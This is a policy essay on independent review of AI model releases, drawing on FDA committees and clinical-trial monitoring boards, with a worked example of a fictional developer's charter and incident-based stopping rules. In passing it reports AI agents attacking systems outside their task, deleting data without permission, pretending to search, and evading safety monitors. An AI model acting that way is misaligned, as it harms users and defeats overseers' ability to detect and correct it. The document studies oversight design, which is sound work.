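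Some of the danger from AI comes before release. A failed drug usually sits on a shelf, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, but a thief could steal and run an unreleased model. Developers also use unreleased models themselves. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own evaluations, so a review at the release decision would have come too late.

A company can recall a drug, and a developer that runs a model on its own computers can likewise withdraw it or restrict access. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) gives this control over the model as a key reason for releasing models in stages. But once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can keep a copy. Publishing weights should therefore require stronger evidence than any earlier stage of release.

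AI reviewers also have much less time. A drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models often last only 10 to 15 months, according to Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that an early version of the June 2026 executive order gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, and that the final order cut this to 30. Ninety days would be 20% to 30% of such a model's life, and 30 days would be 7% to 10%. Developers earn back much of a model's cost in its first few months on sale, according to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, so they have a strong reason to resist a long review.

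### What a developer could copy now

A monitoring board's charter works because the sponsor and the board agree to it before anyone sees the results. An AI developer and its reviewers could do the same. Unlike a trial's charter, theirs would also have to define what counts as a new model and cover internal use.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) proposes that each developer publish a map of who can stop a release, who can override that person, and who must be told about the override. A developer could do this without waiting for others or revealing what its models can do.

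AI developers could just as easily adopt the practice of giving reasons when they respond to advice, although medicine offers few good examples because the FDA seldom answers its committees in detail. The practice works only if an identifiable person makes the decision and replies early enough for others to react. At most developers that person would be the chief executive, who Stelling and colleagues found generally keeps substantial discretion over releases.

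Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a Swedish precedent in which a council of senior judges gives its opinion on proposed laws before parliament votes. The judges can't stop a bill, but their opinion appears with it, so a government that ignores them does so openly. An AI developer could likewise publish its reviewers' recommendation and its own reply on the day of release, leaving out anything that would help an attacker.

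### What would need to change

Stopping boundaries work in medicine because statisticians can calculate how often chance alone would produce a given difference in deaths between trial groups. They can't do this calculation for most AI risks. Rules fixed in advance would still be useful, because they would keep a developer from lowering the standard after seeing the results.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a plan for developing advanced AI in a single project, proposes stopping work if a model crosses a danger threshold and resuming only after the technical team has made a documented case to the board. Any worried employee could pause work briefly, but longer pauses would need more senior approval. The board would need more than a simple majority for decisions that might be irreversible. This rule would suit decisions about publishing model weights, provided the larger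 majority was needed to publish and not to refuse.

Private access to evidence does not carry over directly from clinical trials to AI. Unlike a trial's sponsor, an AI developer has usually been testing its model for months before outside reviewers begin, so the reviewers know less than the company, and the company can more easily dismiss their advice.

Reviewers could regain some of this advantage by writing tests the developer never sees and telling it only the overall result. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures and protect those measures from gaming. They would give auditors access to the model's internals, training records and staff, so that auditors rely less on the company's own account.

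The FDA can discuss a drug in public because knowing how many patients had strokes doesn't help anyone cause a stroke, but a detailed account of how a model helped testers break into a network could help someone else do the same. The June order makes the government's own tests of cyber capabilities classified, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

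Time is also a problem, because the FDA's 15 days' notice before a hearing would use up half of a 30-day review. Public hearings therefore seem better suited to setting danger thresholds, before any particular model is waiting for review, than to deciding on individual releases.

### What depends on people outside the company

Reviewers with no ties to a developer are hard to find. There are only about five frontier developers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), and many of the people who understand their models have worked for one of them. Excluding everyone with past ties would leave too few reviewers. Requiring reviewers to sell their shares in developers and disclose past work would be more practical. Brundage and colleagues also propose waiting periods for people moving between AI companies and auditors.

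Reviewers are hard to protect from dismissal even in medicine, where the laws naming the vaccine committee protected its role but did not protect its members from being dismissed. A contract could forbid an AI developer to dismiss its reviewers or withdraw their access, but the company might release the model before a court enforced the contract.

A monitoring board can also rely on the FDA. If the heart company ignored a serious warning, the agency could halt the trial and later refuse to approve the tablet. The company will also want approval for its next drug. Carpenter and Ezell think this gives even profitable drug companies a strong reason to behave well.

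An AI reviewer whose company ignores a warning usually has no comparable authority to turn to. The June order doesn't even require developers to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

The government has intervened anyway. In June 2026 the administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and OpenAI apparently limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies at the government's request, according to Hyperdimensional. Its writer, a former White House staff member, called this a licensing system in practice and complained that nobody, including the officials running it, knew what a developer had to do to pass. Without a written standard, a reviewer can't easily warn a company that it is failing.

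A legal duty to undergo review can also fail if the reviewer runs out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposed framework that would require a federal evaluation before release but would not let the evaluator block it. If the evaluator missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, so an understaffed agency would in effect clear models it hadn't finished testing.

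The FDA once had a similar problem. A 1938 law gave it only 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug, and Congress extended the limit to 180 days in 1962, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models.

### The argument over drug-style approval

AI reviewers lack a regulator, and an approval system would give them one. Developers would have to test their models, and the regulator would use the results to decide whether to allow their release. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that officials were considering releasing models only once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). But the draft order that followed left participation voluntary for developers, and Trump cancelled it an hour before he was due to sign it,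 according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal*.

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the conditions for approval regulation exist yet, but they think regulators could create them. They suggest that regulators first learn from lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, while researchers develop standard tests. Governments could look for unreported models by tracking the computing power needed to train them, and would have to coordinate so that developers couldn't avoid the rules by moving abroad.

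The FDA's own powers grew in this way. A 1906 law let the government remove harmful medicines from sale, the 1938 law added review before sale, and since 1962 companies have had to prove that their drugs work. Even now enforcement is patchy. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the drugs' makers had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. Carpenter and Ezell also acknowledge that learning by experience could be disastrous if society couldn't recover from the first serious accident.

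*Certified Safe* is more optimistic, partly because few companies can afford to train a frontier model and they all do it in much the same way. The proposal borrows from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs. A developer would need permission to start a very large training run. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to check each one. The developer would run the experiments after training. If the model passed, the regulator would set the terms of its release.

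This would save time because much of the work would happen before the model was finished. But two of the five main challenges listed in the proposal are drawing up a complete list of requirements and designing reliable experiments to check them. Carpenter and Ezell also say that approval needs better tests.

The proposal also relies on a flattering statistic about the FAA, that only two people had died in American commercial aviation since 2010. That count excludes the 346 people killed abroad in two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite those crashes as a warning because the regulator had let Boeing check much of its own aircraft.

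Out of Control opposes any requirement for approval before release. The FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol three years after it became available in Europe, and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. The article cites estimates that these and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials are rarely blamed for deaths caused by delay, but they are blamed when a drug they approved kills someone.

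The article also argues that requiring approval would favour large companies that can afford lawyers, and that requiring it for a tool that produces speech could violate the US Constitution. It questions whether "proven safe" means anything for a product with countless uses.

Supporters of approval reply that compensation after the harm isn't enough. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that insurance and lawsuits work only if someone can pay for the damage, which nobody could do after a catastrophe. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* adds that enforcement now often depends on journalists, whistleblowers or outside researchers noticing a problem, whereas approval would require developers to show that their products are safe.

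The FDA asks whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for particular patients, and doesn't require proof that the drug is safe. The critics are right that nobody can prove a general-purpose model safe, but an AI regulator could likewise ask whether a model with certain safeguards was safe enough for a certain group of users.

The harm caused by delay is a more serious objection. It is weaker for dangers such as biological weapons, which could kill people who would never benefit from the model. This supports requiring approval for a few extreme risks, but not for everything a model can do. Voluntary review would largely remove the objection about speech, but developers could refuse it.

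### Proposals for new review bodies

Most proposals for new AI reviewers borrow from banking, aviation or financial auditing. None appears to be modeled on monitoring boards, and it is less clear whether anyone has proposed a counterpart to the FDA's advisory committees. Rosenbacke and colleagues list fifty older ways of checking power, from football referees to the registration of medical trials, but include neither body. One reason may be that much of the debate is about who should be able to stop a release, and neither medical body can do that.

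In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body like the one that polices Wall Street brokers. AI developers would fund it, but most of its board members would be independent. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers could offer a model in the United States only if it passed, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

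Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a federal agency that can block or reverse a model's release (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). But the draft bill his company showed lawmakers in October would let the government act only if a model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control (The Business Times, *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*). Only the Commerce Department could ask for a halt, and only federal judges in Washington could order one (Truthout, *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*).

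This is a much higher standard than monitoring boards use. The torcetrapib board recommended stopping the trial because too many patients had already died, without having to show that a set number of others were about to die.

On 30 November Amodei proposed broader rules, including risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. These rules would address the danger from models that haven't been released, which a review at release can't do.

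Rosenbacke and colleagues propose starting with a contract because a law would take longer. Developers would pay into a common fund for supervisors who work inside each company. A supervisor with a concern would take it to a named executive, then to the company's board, and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. Someone who doesn't report to the chief executive could stop a very large training run, the release of a highly capable model, or the use of AI agents outside a secure test environment.

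The independent body would be paid from a pooled fund, with no contributor supplying more than 20%. This would keep a developer from directly paying its own supervisor, but the industry would still be paying for its own supervision. If five developers each paid the maximum and one left, the other four couldn't fill the gap without exceeding the limit, so the body would also need money from investors.

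Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a developer facing a costly order to stop could leave the contract or move the work abroad, and that lasting oversight will need a law. They also propose withholding the power to stop training and releases until enough developers have signed, so that the first to join don't fall behind their rivals. An oversight body might still not use that power. Switzerland's banking regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. Three of the four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

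Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors check a developer's safety claims and examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally. They define four levels of assurance, of which the top two aren't yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Directors, executives and, in some cases, regulators would see the full report, and the public might get a summary or a redacted version. The plan mostly leaves out models with published weights.

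These auditors would have no power to stop a release. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might do such work, are also among the paper's many authors. Still, auditing could supply much of what the contract needs, because a supervisor deciding whether to stop a release would have evidence that didn't come only from the developer.

The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are so few frontier developers. But Tech Policy Press's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that industry has some influence over the government's existing evaluations.

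## A worked example: reviewing one staged model release

Suppose a fictional developer, Larkfield, wants to release an AI agent that writes code and does office work using its customers' files and accounts. The timetable, charter and incident counts in this example are illustrative, and the design has not been tested. A five-member board monitors the agent confidentially from its first use inside the company until 90 days after general release. A separate panel holds one public hearing before general release.

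### Stages and timetable

Larkfield's stages follow common practice. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that seven developers disclose their release stages. Typical stages are internal use, testing by trusted outsiders, release in some products or countries, and general availability.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company first restricted internal use, then made the model widely available to staff as a coding agent. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of outside organisations got access next, with paying ChatGPT users and developers due to follow "in the coming days". A few days would give an outside board very little evidence from real customers, so Larkfield moves more slowly.

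| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| −14 | Larkfield and the board sign the charter, and the board's testers start attacking the safeguards |
| 1 | 300 employees start using the agent |
| 22 | Fifty paying customers start, running 10,000 tasks a day between them |
| 42 | The board's first scheduled review, after 200,000 customer tasks |
| 47 | Public notice of the hearing |
| 62 | The board's second scheduled review, after 400,000 customer tasks |
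| 64 | Larkfield and the board publish their documents for the hearing |
| 71 | Public hearing |
| 78 | Deadline for Larkfield's written reply to the panel |
| 80 | Earliest date for general release |

Larkfield earns money from the agent from day 22, and only the last 18 of the 80 days are spent on the hearing. This weakens an objection Larkfield might raise, that 80 days is too long when major models come out roughly every 110 days, an estimate cited in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025).

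### The main charter clauses

| Clause | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Incidents | Two outside engineers decide whether each incident is severe, without knowing the running total. Undecided cases count as severe. |
| Evidence | The board's statistician gets a live copy of the task and incident logs, and the board can interview staff. |
| Pause | The board meets within a day if the count reaches a threshold or another trigger occurs, and normally recommends a pause. |
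| Reply | The chief executive answers a pause recommendation in writing within 48 hours, and any other recommendation within seven days. |
| Refusal | If Larkfield refuses, no new users may join, and its directors must vote within three days. The board may publish its recommendation, without technical details, seven days after making it. |
| Changes | A new version or a major new tool restarts the count. Larkfield gets one restart after a pause. |
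| Tenure | Members serve until 90 days after general release. Only an outside arbitrator can remove one, for misconduct or incapacity, and the remaining members choose the replacement. |
| Money | Larkfield deposits all the members' fees with a bank before day 1 and pays their legal costs if someone sues them. |

An incident is severe if the agent, without permission, permanently destroys a customer's data, exposes confidential information, moves more than $10,000 or breaks into a computer system. Larkfield can correct factual errors in the board's reports, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits, but can't change the conclusions.

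### What each body sees

The board sees incidents broken down by type, because the total can fall while one type becomes more common. In OpenAI's tests, Astra produced fewer warning flags overall than the previous model, but more flags for searching for passwords and other credentials. The board also gets customer complaints, the results of outside tests and the full record of every severe incident.

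A university chooses the hearing panel's nine members after an open call. They receive the incident totals, a description of the safeguards, and the written views of the board and Larkfield, but nothing that would help someone attack or misuse the agent.

The members' main question is whether the public should accept the expected harm. The charter treats one severe incident per 100,000 tasks as acceptable. That rate means one incident every ten days with fifty customers, but ten a day if general release brings a million tasks a day. A rate that seemed tolerable in a trial may therefore be too high for general release. Members vote at the same time and then explain their votes.

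### How often incidents happen in practice

OpenAI has published figures that help show whether Larkfield's rates are realistic. Before releasing Astra, it took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had the new model redo the last step of each in a simulated environment. An automated monitor flagged 34 cases at severity 3 or above, or 63 per 100,000, compared with 73 for the previous model. OpenAI defines severity 3 as behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

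At that rate, Larkfield's board would see about 125 flags in 200,000 tasks. Many might involve no lasting damage, which is why Larkfield's definition is narrower. OpenAI's earlier monitoring of real internal coding work found much lower rates. IT Brief UK reports about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in tens of millions of sessions, or between 1 and 10 per 100,000, and many of those came from deliberate tests. The two sets of figures were measured differently, so comparing them can't establish whether Astra is worse. But they make one to three severe incidents per 100,000 tasks plausible for an agent like Larkfield's.

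Larkfield could try to forecast its rate before any customer used the agent. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested a similar method on ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5. However, one kind of misbehaviour, in which the model used a browser as a calculator while pretending to search, occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 responses when they had predicted 1.7. The board has to tell a rate of 1 from a rate of 3, so a forecast can't replace counting what happens to real customers. Requiring a forecast would still be worthwhile, because a large error would show the board that Larkfield didn't understand its own agent.

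### The stopping rule

The charter treats 1 severe incident per 100,000 tasks as acceptable and 3 as unacceptable. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing exactly k of them:

P(k) = e<sup>−λ</sup> λ<sup>k</sup> / k!

Here λ is the expected number of incidents. After 200,000 tasks, λ is 2 for an acceptable agent. The probability of four or fewer incidents is

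e<sup>−2</sup> × (1 + 2 + 2 + 1.33 + 0.67) = 0.135 × 7 = 0.947

If the board calls for a pause at five or more incidents, it will pause an acceptable agent about 5% of the time. For an unacceptable agent, λ is 6 and the probability of four or fewer incidents is e<sup>−6</sup> × 115, or 0.285, so the board would pause that agent about 71% of the time.

After 400,000 tasks the expected numbers are 4 and 12, and the board can use a threshold of eight.

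| Pause if severe incidents reach | False alarms (true rate 1 per 100,000) | Detection (true rate 3 per 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in the first 200,000 tasks | 5.3% | 71% |
| 8 in 400,000 tasks | 5.1% | 91% |
| Either of these | 8.1% | 92% |
| 6 in the first 200,000 tasks, or 8 in 400,000 | 5.6% | 91% |

Using both looks raises the false alarm rate, as repeated tests do in a clinical trial, because an acceptable agent can fail either look by chance. For example, it could pass the first look with four incidents in 200,000 tasks, then fail the second after four more in the next 200,000. Cases like this raise the false alarm rate from 5.3% to 8.1%.

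The board could bring the rate back down to 5.6% by raising the first threshold to six. But it would then catch only 55% of unacceptable agents at the first look, instead of 71%. Larkfield should probably keep the thresholds of five and eight, because a false alarm causes a short pause, while a missed problem harms customers.

The board can act on the fifth incident as soon as it happens, without waiting for a scheduled review. Acting early doesn't add to the false alarm rate, because the incident count can't go down. An agent with five incidents after 150,000 tasks will still have at least five after 200,000.

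The rule is less decisive for rates between the two limits. An agent with 2 incidents per 100,000 tasks would reach one of the thresholds about 59% of the time. Incidents may also come in clusters, for instance if one faulty update deletes ten customers' files. The formula would then be wrong, and members would have to look at the causes as well as the count.

After general release, the board needs a new rule. If the agent handles a million tasks a day, the board could recommend a pause on any day with 22 or more severe incidents. An acceptable agent would have about a 6% chance of triggering a false alarm over 90 days. The board would catch an unacceptable agent on the first day about 95% of the time, but about 30 severe incidents would have happened by the end of that day.

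### What the count can miss

Suppose the agent completes 200,000 tasks without a severe incident. If the expected number of incidents is λ, the probability of seeing none is e<sup>−λ</sup>, which falls to 5% when λ is about 3. The board can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3 per 200,000 tasks, or 1.5 per 100,000.

The board can learn little from this about the risk of a rare catastrophe. If the agent caused one every 10 million tasks, the board would have a 98% chance of seeing none in the first 200,000. After general release, the agent would cause one about every ten days. To rule out that rate with 95% confidence, the board would need about 30 million tasks without a catastrophe, which would take Larkfield's fifty customers eight years. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) similarly warns that a simulation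 of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million.

*GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary posted on LessWrong, objects more broadly to drawing conclusions about a model's alignment from flags on everyday tasks. The objection is fair for rare dangers, but a count of flags can still show how often customers lose their files.

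The board also counts only the incidents that somebody notices. If Larkfield's monitor misses half of them, an agent with a true rate of 3 per 100,000 will look like one with a rate of 1.5, and the chance of catching it over both looks falls from 92% to 31%. This problem may be growing, since OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to.

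The board's statistician should therefore plant fake incidents in the logs and count how many the monitor catches. Checking whether the monitor also caught the incidents described in complaints would help too. OpenAI says its internal monitor caught every case that employees reported separately, but people and monitors may both notice the most obvious cases.

### Triggers that need no count

Some events should lead to a pause even if they happen only once:

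- Tests show that the agent has crossed a capability threshold that requires stronger safeguards than it has.
- Someone finds a repeatable way to defeat a safeguard against serious misuse.
- The agent disables its monitor or attacks a real system outside its task.
- The monitor stops working, or catches fewer than 80% of the planted incidents.
- Someone steals the model's weights.

In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached its "Critical" capability threshold for hacking, and paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Because the threshold depends on what a model can do, OpenAI didn't have to wait for an attack before pausing work.

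The third trigger applies only to real systems because simulated attacks are harder to interpret. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra attacked simulated targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. But the model often suspected it was in a simulation. The board should still see results like these and use its judgement.

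A person should also have to confirm any automated flag. OpenAI's highest severity level, for actions that form part of a broader plan against its users or developers, has been triggered only by mistake or in artificial tests. Larkfield could restrict the affected customer's agent while an engineer checks the flag.

### If Larkfield agrees to pause

On day 36, after 150,000 customer tasks, the agent causes its fifth severe incident by deleting a customer's database. The board meets the next day under the pause clause, finds that four of the five incidents involved deleted databases, and recommends a pause. Larkfield agrees that evening. It accepts no new tasks, and its staff supervise any running task that would be dangerous to stop halfway.

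Larkfield spends two weeks fixing the fault. OpenAI paused some of its training for as long in the summer of 2026, so a developer can evidently survive such a delay. Under the changes clause, Larkfield must then restart the count from zero, because the first 150,000 tasks tested a different version.

Restarts are limited because an agent could pass by chance even if the repair did nothing. If the true rate stayed at 3 per 100,000, the agent would have about an 8% chance of completing 400,000 tasks without another pause. With three attempts, it would have a 21% chance of doing so at least once. After a second pause, the agent is therefore restricted to employees again.

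The charter does not help the five customers already harmed, who would have to rely on their own contracts with Larkfield. It also does not protect customers who depend on the agent and lose it for two weeks.

### If Larkfield refuses

Suppose the chief executive replies instead that four of the incidents had the same cause, that engineers have already fixed it, and that the agent will keep running. This could be a good argument. The reply clause requires him to put it in writing so the board can check whether the fix works.

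If the board still wants a pause, the refusal clause prevents Larkfield from adding users and sends the dispute to the company's directors. OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, company leaders can approve or reject them, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. Larkfield's charter adds outside members, deadlines and a right to publish.

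At 10,000 tasks a day and 3 severe incidents per 100,000 tasks, customers would suffer about another two severe incidents in the seven days before the board could publish. After general release, they would suffer about 60 in the 48 hours allowed for a reply. The charter should therefore say that, once the model is generally released, the reply deadline shortens to four hours, in which about five incidents would still occur.

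If the directors support the chief executive, nobody can make Larkfield stop. Publishing the recommendation might persuade customers to leave. The board could also warn government testers, but they can't order a halt either. The fifty existing customers remain exposed, along with anyone else the agent might harm.

### If Larkfield tries to replace the board

After the dispute, Larkfield announces that it wants a new board with "deeper technical expertise". The tenure clause lets the current members stay until 90 days after general release unless the arbitrator finds misconduct or incapacity, and the money clause prevents Larkfield from stopping their pay. To make dismissal less attractive, the charter should also say that any attempt to remove the board freezes the release at its current stage and that the board may announce the attempt the same day.

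Larkfield could still choose a friendlier board for its next model. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Larkfield's charter could require three of the five members to stay on for the next model, though members who hoped to stay might become less critical.

The company could also break the contract, cut off the board's access to the logs and release the agent to everyone before a court could step in. An internal auditor could check beforehand who is able to cut off that access or override a pause. Gomez and colleagues think such checks stay valid longer than tests of a model, because a company's lines of authority change less often. But the auditor would report to Larkfield's directors, who might themselves be trying to get rid of the board.
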